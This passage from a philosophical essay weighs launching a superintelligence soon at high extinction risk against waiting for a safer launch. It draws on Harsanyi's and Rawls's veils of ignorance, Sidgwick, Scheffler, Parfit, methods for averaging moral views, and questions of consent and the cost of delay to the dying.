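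Fear for oneself doesn't necessarily make people respond to warnings about extinction either. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Self-concern may not explain this, since people would lose their jobs and children to extinction too. They may have found extinction harder to believe or more unpleasant to think about.

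### Separating one's own death from humanity's

None of these surveys varies the respondent's own stake while keeping everything else the same. A better experiment would describe a hypothetical gamble that offers everyone now alive 20 more years of life, and randomly vary what people risk in return. Each participant would state the highest risk they would accept.

The table shows how three ideal choosers would answer, assuming that people have 40 years left and that humanity's future contains 10¹⁸ life-years whether or not anyone takes the gamble.

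| What people risk | Purely self-interested person | Planner who counts only existing people | Impartial planner, total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chance x that everyone dies this year | 33% | 33% | 1 in 6 million |
| The certain death this year of a random share x of people, after which humanity recovers | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A chance x that everyone then alive dies in 300 years | Any risk | Any risk | 1 in 6 million |

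A participant's own chance of dying is the same whether a random share of people die or either everyone dies or no one does. If participants accept much less risk in the second case, they must care about something beyond their own survival, such as humanity's future. Moving extinction 300 years away removes the participant's own death but leaves almost all of the future at stake, so participants who were mainly protecting themselves should accept far more risk.

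Moving the date also spares the participant's family and everyone else now alive. Researchers could separate self-concern from concern for these people by setting the extinction 50 years away and comparing participants of different ages. A self-interested 70-year-old with 15 years left, or 35 with the gamble, would accept any risk. A self-interested 20-year-old with 60 years left, or 80 with the gamble, would lose 30 of those 80 years if extinction came, and would accept a risk of up to 67 per cent. A planner who counts everyone alive would give the same answer at any age. The researchers would also need to ask about children and grandchildren, since a 70-year-old might refuse the gamble for their sake.

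Another version could give the extra 20 years only to people born after every participant has died. A purely self-interested person would then refuse any risk of dying this year, while an impartial planner would accept about as much risk as before.

Participants would have to be told that nobody learns of the extinction in advance, or they might react to the gloom of knowing the world is doomed. They would also need to be able to give answers far below 1 per cent. Distance in time would have some effect. In the studies by Law et al., a life 100 to 1,000 years in the future counted for roughly 15 to 45 per cent less than one today. That could somewhat raise the risk people accept, but not from 33 per cent to near certainty.

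## How can self-concern and impartial concern be combined in one judgement?

Few people are purely self-interested or perfectly impartial. Most care a great deal about themselves and their families, a little about strangers and, when surveyed, somewhat about humanity's future. When the self-interested person and the impartial planner disagree about a gamble, someone with both kinds of concern needs a way to decide between them.

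### An equal chance of being anyone

In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi proposed a way to derive impartiality from self-interest. In his thought experiment, you choose for a whole society before you know which member you are, with an equal chance of being each one. Even if you care only about yourself, you have to consider everyone, because any of their lives might be yours. Philosophers call this a veil of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* traces the general idea back to David Hume's "judicious spectator".

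Suppose a society has two members, one with 60 years left and the other with one, and a successful launch would give each of them another 20. If each considered only their own interests, the younger would accept up to a 25 per cent risk of death and the older up to about 95 per cent. Someone with an equal chance of being either person expects 30.5 years without the launch and 50.5 after a successful one, so they would break even at a risk of 1 − 30.5/50.5, or about 40 per cent.

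Harsanyi called this chooser an impartial observer. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the argument requires the observer to maximize expected utility and to imagine having each person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If the younger person dreads death more than the figures suggest, the observer has to count the gamble as that much worse for them.

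Harsanyi's best-known theorem reaches a similar conclusion without the veil. It assumes that if one prospect is at least as good as another for every person, it is at least as good overall. On this assumption, for the people now alive, a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of a random half of them.

Critics have questioned whether these arguments support adding up wellbeing. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, describes the objection by the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark that Harsanyi's utilities only represent preferences between gambles, and that he never connected them to wellbeing. For example, if utility is the square root of wellbeing, two people with 5 units of wellbeing each have a total utility of 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with none have a total of 3.2, although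 total wellbeing is the same. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the curve that makes a person cautious about their own life also makes the observer give priority to people who are badly off.

The verdict on the existential gamble depends even more on who counts as "anyone". Suppose declining leads to the modest permanent future in which people live 1,400 years each. An observer who could only be someone now alive should refuse any risk, as a self-interested person would. An observer who could be anyone who ever lives in whichever outcome comes about should want the highest average wellbeing, and the break-even risk is then 56 per cent.

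The observer could also be a merely possible person, who might never exist. If there are 10¹⁵ possible people, about 71 per cent of them live in the flourishing future, for 1,400 years each, so the observer can expect about 1,000 years. In the modest future 0.007 per cent of them live, so the observer can expect about a tenth of a year. The break-even risk is 99.99 per cent, as on the total view. A larger pool of possible people would shrink both expectations in the same proportion, so the pool's size doesn't affect the break-even risk as long as it is finite.

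That calculation treats never existing as a life of zero years, which assumes that we can compare existing with never existing. Crooked Timber's *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023), a post on an academic group blog, rejects this version of the veil because the set of possible people is infinite, and concludes that we should maximize average utility. (With an infinite pool, the observer's chance of being born would be zero in every outcome.)

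Utilitarians have long disagreed about whether to count people who might never exist. According to Crooked Timber's *Utilitarianism* (2026), the classical utilitarians counted the current population and the children who would actually be born, but not hypothetical extra people who might raise total happiness. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick did count them. In a passage quoted in Pomona College lecture notes, he says the best population size is the one that maximizes the number of people multiplied by their average happiness.

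Leaving out people who never exist causes a different problem. Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, imagine the first generation choosing between leaving no descendants and saving so that a second generation can live much better than they do. Behind the veil, the choosers can reason that they must be the first generation, because they already exist and the second generation will exist only if they decide to create it. If they care only about themselves, they will save nothing and leave no descendants.

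People deciding whether to launch a superintelligence could reason in the same way. They know that most later generations depend on their choice, so they must be among the people now alive, and the veil hides only which of these people they are. They would then make the same choice as the planner who counts only existing people.

Gustafsson and Mogensen suggest that the choosers should treat their decision as evidence of what society does, not as the cause of it. Choosing to save would be good news, because it would suggest that they live in a society that saves, where they might belong to the better-off second generation. If the choosers also prefer whatever gives everyone better prospects at each stage of the decision, they will maximize average wellbeing.

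This leaves open how likely the chooser should think it is that they belong to a generation that may never exist. One way to reach the average view is to weight the average in each outcome by that outcome's probability. But a chooser who is sure to exist might think they are more likely to find themselves in an outcome with more people. In the running example, the flourishing future has about 7,000 people for every person who will ever have lived if humanity dies out now. Even if success had a one-in-a-thousand chance, this chooser would think it about 88 per cent likely that they were in the flourishing future.

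The chooser would then accept about a 99.99 per cent risk of extinction rather than take the modest future. This is nearly what they would do if they held the total view, but their reason is much worse. They count extinction as a very small loss because the people it prevents from existing are not behind the veil.

### Rawls's more cautious choosers

The philosopher John Rawls made the veil of ignorance famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but he did not let the people behind it calculate their chances. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Rawls's choosers also differ from Harsanyi's in that they represent social classes instead of individuals and follow a "maximin" rule, which means picking the option whose worst outcome is best.

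Someone with 40 years left who followed this rule would refuse the gamble however small the risk, because its worst outcome is immediate death. But if what matters is humanity's fate, the rule gives them no basis for choosing between a 50 per cent risk of extinction now and a 1 per cent risk in 70 years, because the worst outcome is the same in both cases and its probability doesn't count.

Blaming Rawls for this result would be unfair. According to *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, he did not think maximin was rational when the probabilities are known, or always rational when they are unknown. He recommended it under special conditions, including that the choosers care very little about gaining more than their guaranteed minimum. This is hardly true of someone who could gain more than a thousand years of life. Gustafsson and Mogensen add that Rawls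 did not apply maximin to saving for later generations and suggested nothing to replace it.

Neither version of the veil gives a self-interested person a reason to be impartial. A healthy 20-year-old and a dying 80-year-old know who they are and can ask why they should choose as if they didn't. The veil shows what being impartial would require of them, but not how much weight they should give impartiality.

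### How much self-concern is reasonable?

Sidgwick thought that reason could not settle conflicts between self-interest and impartial concern. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he considered it reasonable to pursue one's own greatest happiness, and equally reasonable to pursue everyone's. He found no argument that would move a consistent egoist to benevolence, because the difference between one person and another seemed to him real and fundamental. Prudence and benevolence would always agree if, say, God rewarded people for their sacrifices, but Sidgwick didn't think philosophy could prove this. Where the two conflicted, people would have to follow whichever impulse was stronger.

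On this view, someone who knows both break-even risks still has a clear answer whenever prudence and benevolence agree. The table shows where they agree in the running example.

| If the chooser declines | Both favour gambling | They conflict | Both favour declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever takes the gamble | Below 97.1% | 97.1% to 99.99% | Above 99.99% |
| The gamble comes round again in 70 years with a 1% risk | Below 1% | 1% to 97.1% | Above 97.1% |
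| Humanity has a modest permanent future with 1,400-year lives | Never | Up to 99.99% | Above 99.99% |

Sidgwick's view is therefore fairly helpful when the alternative is never to gamble, but it offers almost no guidance on a long wait or a modest future.

Samuel Scheffler gave a more definite answer in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He argued that people may, but need not, give their own interests more weight than a stranger's. If the extra weight is M, you may choose a worse outcome as long as the loss of overall good is no more than M times the sacrifice you avoid. Someone with an M of 100 may keep a year of their own life even if giving it up would add 99 years to other people's.

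No such permission comes close to allowing a launch now, at a 50 per cent risk, instead of one in 70 years at a 1 per cent risk. A person who waits gives up an expected 700 years and keeps 40, a loss of 660. If they launch now, everyone else loses about 4.9 × 10¹⁷ expected life-years. The person would therefore need an M of about 740 trillion to be allowed to launch now.

A smaller M makes almost no difference, because a launch that benefits the chooser also benefits everyone else alive. The planner would accept an extra extinction risk of up to one in 90,000 to give all eight billion people now alive 1,400 years each. A chooser who counts their own life a thousand times may exceed that limit by only about one part in eight million. Even someone who gives their own life as much weight as all eight billion combined may accept only twice the risk, or one in 45,000.

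Scheffler's permission is better suited to conflicts between small numbers of people. Suppose a gamble carries a 50 per cent chance of death and gives survivors 20 more years. A person with one year left gains 9.5 years on average, while someone with 60 years left loses 20. If only these two people were affected, the gamble would reduce the overall good by 10.5 years, and the dying person would need an M of about 1.1 to be permitted to take it. If a hundred people with 60 years left were affected, the dying person would need an M of about 210.

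The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected that a permission of this kind allows too much, because it would let people harm others for their own benefit, not just decline to make sacrifices for them. Refusing to give up your last year to save a stranger is different from killing a stranger to gain more years. Launching is more like the second case for anyone who did not agree to it.

Derek Parfit questioned self-concern in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagines surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. He can't be both of them, and nothing makes him one more than the other, so he has ceased to exist. Yet he thinks this would be about as good as ordinary survival. He concludes that what matters is having the right psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, rather than being the same person. These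 connections weaken over time.

If self-concern should weaken as connections of memory and plans weaken, a 1,400-year life is much less attractive, because the person who might be alive in the year 3000 would share few of your memories or plans. The table assumes that these connections, and therefore self-concern, halve in strength after a fixed number of years. It uses Bostrom's constant death rates, under which someone with a remaining life expectancy of 40 years has a 17 per cent chance of living to see a launch in 70 years.

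| Connection halves every | Break-even risk, now or never | Value of launching now at a 50% risk | Value of waiting 70 years for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 97% | 700 years | 274 years |
| 50 years | 62% | 34.3 years | 28.5 years |
| 20 years | 41% | 14.1 years | 16.9 years |

If the connection halves in less than about 32 years, a purely self-interested person should wait, just as the planner should. The arithmetic is the same as for impatience, but an impatient person might be making a mistake about their own good, whereas Parfit's person has correctly noticed that the person they become in the distant future will hardly be them.

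Parfit also used this comparison to argue against prudence. An egoist claims that it is rational to care less about other people simply because they are other people, but irrational to care less about next century simply because it isn't now. Parfit doubted that anyone could defend both claims. If it is rational for an egoist to ignore strangers, it is hard to see why it would be irrational to discount their own 900th birthday.

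Many philosophers reply that the brain-splitting case is too strange to show what matters in ordinary life, where identity and psychological connection nearly always go together. Parfit thought a person could reasonably accept his view of identity and still keep some special concern for their own future. But his argument makes the boundary between people seem less deep, which is a reason to give strangers more weight. Weaker self-concern and greater concern for strangers both bring the self-interested person closer to the planner in this choice.

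### Mixing the two

None of these philosophers gives a formula for a person who has both concerns. The obvious approach is a weighted sum, whose result depends almost entirely on the units used to measure each concern.

Suppose the chooser adds up life-years, giving each of their own a weight of 1 and each of a stranger's a weight of one billionth. Waiting 70 years reduces the chooser's own expected life by 660 years but gives strangers 4.9 × 10¹⁷ more expected life-years, which count as 490 million after weighting. The chooser should therefore wait, and should still wait if the weight on a stranger's life-year were only 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

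The case for waiting holds even on a conservative estimate of the future population, such as the figure of 10¹⁶ future people on this planet that Häggström cites from Bostrom. If the chooser gives each of these people a billionth of the weight they give themselves, the whole group matters as much to the chooser as ten million copies of the chooser. The chooser should wait if the flourishing future contains more than about 1.2 × 10¹³ life-years, equivalent to a population of ten billion for 1,200 years. This threshold takes into account the other eight billion people now alive, who would also gain from an early launch.

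Someone who cares about strangers only if they are already alive will reach the opposite conclusion. Those strangers have the same 660 years to gain on average, so this kind of altruism adds to the case for launching now.

Another approach is to put each concern on a scale from 0 to 1 before weighing them. The chooser's own good is 0 if they die at once and 1 if they get 1,400 years. Humanity's good is 0 in the empty universe and 1 in the flourishing future.

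| Option | Own good | Humanity's good |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now at a 50% risk | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait 70 years for a 1% risk | 0.029 | 0.99 |

If self-concern has a weight of s and impartial concern has the rest, launching now is worth 0.5 whatever s is, and waiting is worth

0.029s + 0.99(1 − s)

The two are equal when s is 0.49/0.961, or about 0.51. Someone who gives their own good slightly more than half the weight should therefore launch now, while someone who gives it slightly less should wait. (With Bostrom's constant death rate, the person might survive until the later launch, which raises the threshold to about 0.62.)

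Giving self-concern a weight of one half favours the chooser far more than it sounds. The chooser's whole scale covers 1,400 life-years and humanity's covers 10¹⁸, so equal weights make one year of the chooser's life count for as much as about 700 trillion years of other people's. The two methods use the same arithmetic and differ only in how much self-concern counts as moderate.

Forethought studied the same difficulty for a person who is unsure which moral view is correct and wants to average across several. The simplest method gives every view the same scale between extinction and the best feasible future, like the 0-to-1 scales above. Forethought considers this method implausible because its results depend on the size of the universe. About a century ago, astronomers discovered that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. A person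 using this method would then have had to cut the weight of views with linear value to less than a billionth of its former level in choices whose effects hadn't changed.

The same thing happens with self-concern. If the chooser learns that the flourishing future would be a billion times larger, the threshold stays at 0.51. Waiting becomes far more important for everyone else, but the method cancels this out by making each year of the chooser's own life count for a billion times as many years of other people's lives as before.

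Forethought finds two other methods more promising. One sets the scales so that each view has the same standard deviation across a fixed range of possible outcomes, so no view has more at stake than another in general. If a chooser thinks they are equally likely to launch or wait, and uses the possible results of those two options as the range, the threshold is about 0.50, almost the same as before. But if they had fixed the scales before learning that the future was a billion times larger, the news would make them much more willing to wait.

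The other method uses something that the two views already agree about as a common unit. When nobody else is affected, self-interest and impartiality both value an extra year of the chooser's life, and it seems natural to suppose that they value it equally. A stranger's year then counts for 1 − s of the chooser's own. This brings back the simple adding of life-years, and the chooser should wait unless impartial concern has less than about one part in 740 trillion of the weight.

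These methods can disagree sharply. Forethought compares two options under three moral views, one with linear value and two with a ceiling:

| Option | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

If every view has the same scale between extinction and the best future, the safety-focused option is much better and the upside-focused option is far worse than extinction, because one of the views treats dystopia as 10,000 times as bad as the best future is good. If the views are instead scaled to have equal standard deviations, the safety-focused option is only slightly better. If each pair of views has a common unit, the upside-focused option is much better.

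Forethought doesn't firmly conclude which method is right, but argues that under the more plausible ones, views on which value is linear should have more influence when every option is better than extinction. By the same reasoning, the planner should have more influence than the self-interested person over when to launch. Someone who rejects linear value has less reason to agree. If humanity's good has a low enough ceiling, even the simple sum could favour the chooser's own interests.

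It may also be a mistake to treat self-concern as one more moral view, because wanting to live, unlike doubting the total view, doesn't involve uncertainty about which moral view is true. Scheffler's permission fits self-concern better, because it lets people decide how self-interested to be and only limits how much others can lose as a result.

People with different priorities can also bargain instead of averaging. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers trade between people with different values a more likely route to a very good future than everyone coming to share the same values. In the running example, a self-interested person gains from waiting if they have more than about a 46 per cent chance of being alive in 70 years. People who care most about the distant future could therefore pay for research into ordinary medicine for ageing in return for support for a delay.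 If the research raised self-interested people's chance of survival above that threshold, both sides would prefer the later launch, and they could agree on it without deciding how many strangers' lives one life is worth.

### Can one person's reasons justify everyone's risk?

A person with an excellent reason to take the gamble still can't take it alone, because a launch endangers everyone. Häggström notes that the taxi driver who wants to jump the bridge at least asks his passengers, but the head of an AI company has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

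In medicine, the usual answer is informed consent, but it is hard to apply to the whole world. If everyone had a veto and one person in a million refused, there would be 8,000 vetoes. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that anything less than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because people would have no right to opt out. Giving everyone a veto would effectively ban most large projects, including many that have made people richer and healthier.

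Vetoes also favour whatever happens by default. A dying person might equally object that they never agreed to a ban on the technology that could save them. If they could veto the ban and others could veto the launch, neither would be permissible. Anyone who gives a veto only to those who refuse the launch is assuming that people need permission to impose a new danger but not to leave an old one in place.

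Häggström instead proposes collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He wrote in 2025 that neither condition was met. A vote comes surprisingly close to what Harsanyi's observer would recommend. Suppose some people would accept at most a 1 per cent risk of immediate death from a launch, everyone else would accept up to 97 per cent, and the observer scores immediate death as 0 and a successful launch as 1 for each person. If the alternative is never launching, the observer should refuse a 50 per cent risk once the cautious group exceeds about 49 per cent of the population. A majority vote would refuse it once that group exceeds 50 per cent.

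But a majority can't consent on behalf of the minority who would die if the launch failed, and nobody can consent on behalf of people who have not been born. If everyone now alive voted for a gamble with a 90 per cent risk, they would not wrong one another, but a planner who counts later generations might still think the gamble a terrible mistake.

Delay also harms people, mainly those who are old or ill. If a launch today would carry a 50 per cent risk and research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, waiting a year raises each survivor's chance of a 1,400-year life by five percentage points, which adds about 70 expected years. However, about 62 million people will die during that year, and each loses the 700 expected years that an immediate launch would have offered.

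Waiting gives the survivors a total gain about 13 times as large as the total loss to the dying. But comparing people one at a time favours launching at once, because the largest individual loss from waiting is ten times the largest individual gain. Someone who thinks that small benefits to many people shouldn't outweigh a great loss to one could use this comparison to argue against waiting.

The dying have a strong claim to help, but most people think that a claim to be helped is weaker than a claim not to be killed. A hospital may not save a patient by risking the lives of healthy visitors without their consent, even if the patient has more to gain than any visitor has to lose. On this view, the harm from delay is a reason to hurry safety research and look for other treatments, but not to risk the lives of people who refuse. Buchak's rule that we should be especially cautious with other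 people's lives supports the same conclusion.

Someone who sees no moral difference between killing and letting die can't use that argument and has to compare the totals. If waiting one year cuts the risk by a tenth, waiting is better even if they count only people now alive. If the wait is 70 years, people now alive do better with an immediate launch, and only the interests of later generations favour waiting. In that case, someone who also gives no weight to later generations would have to support launching now, even if other people refused.

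People who want a delay may also have to impose it by force. Bostrom warns that enforcing a worldwide pause could require a powerful system of control, which might push the world towards totalitarianism. He adds that a pause with exceptions for national security could move development into military programmes. He is less worried about a leading developer voluntarily using its lead to take extra precautions. That kind of pause needs no new powers over anyone and ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the leaders are at most a few months ahead, so it could not last anywhere near 70 years.
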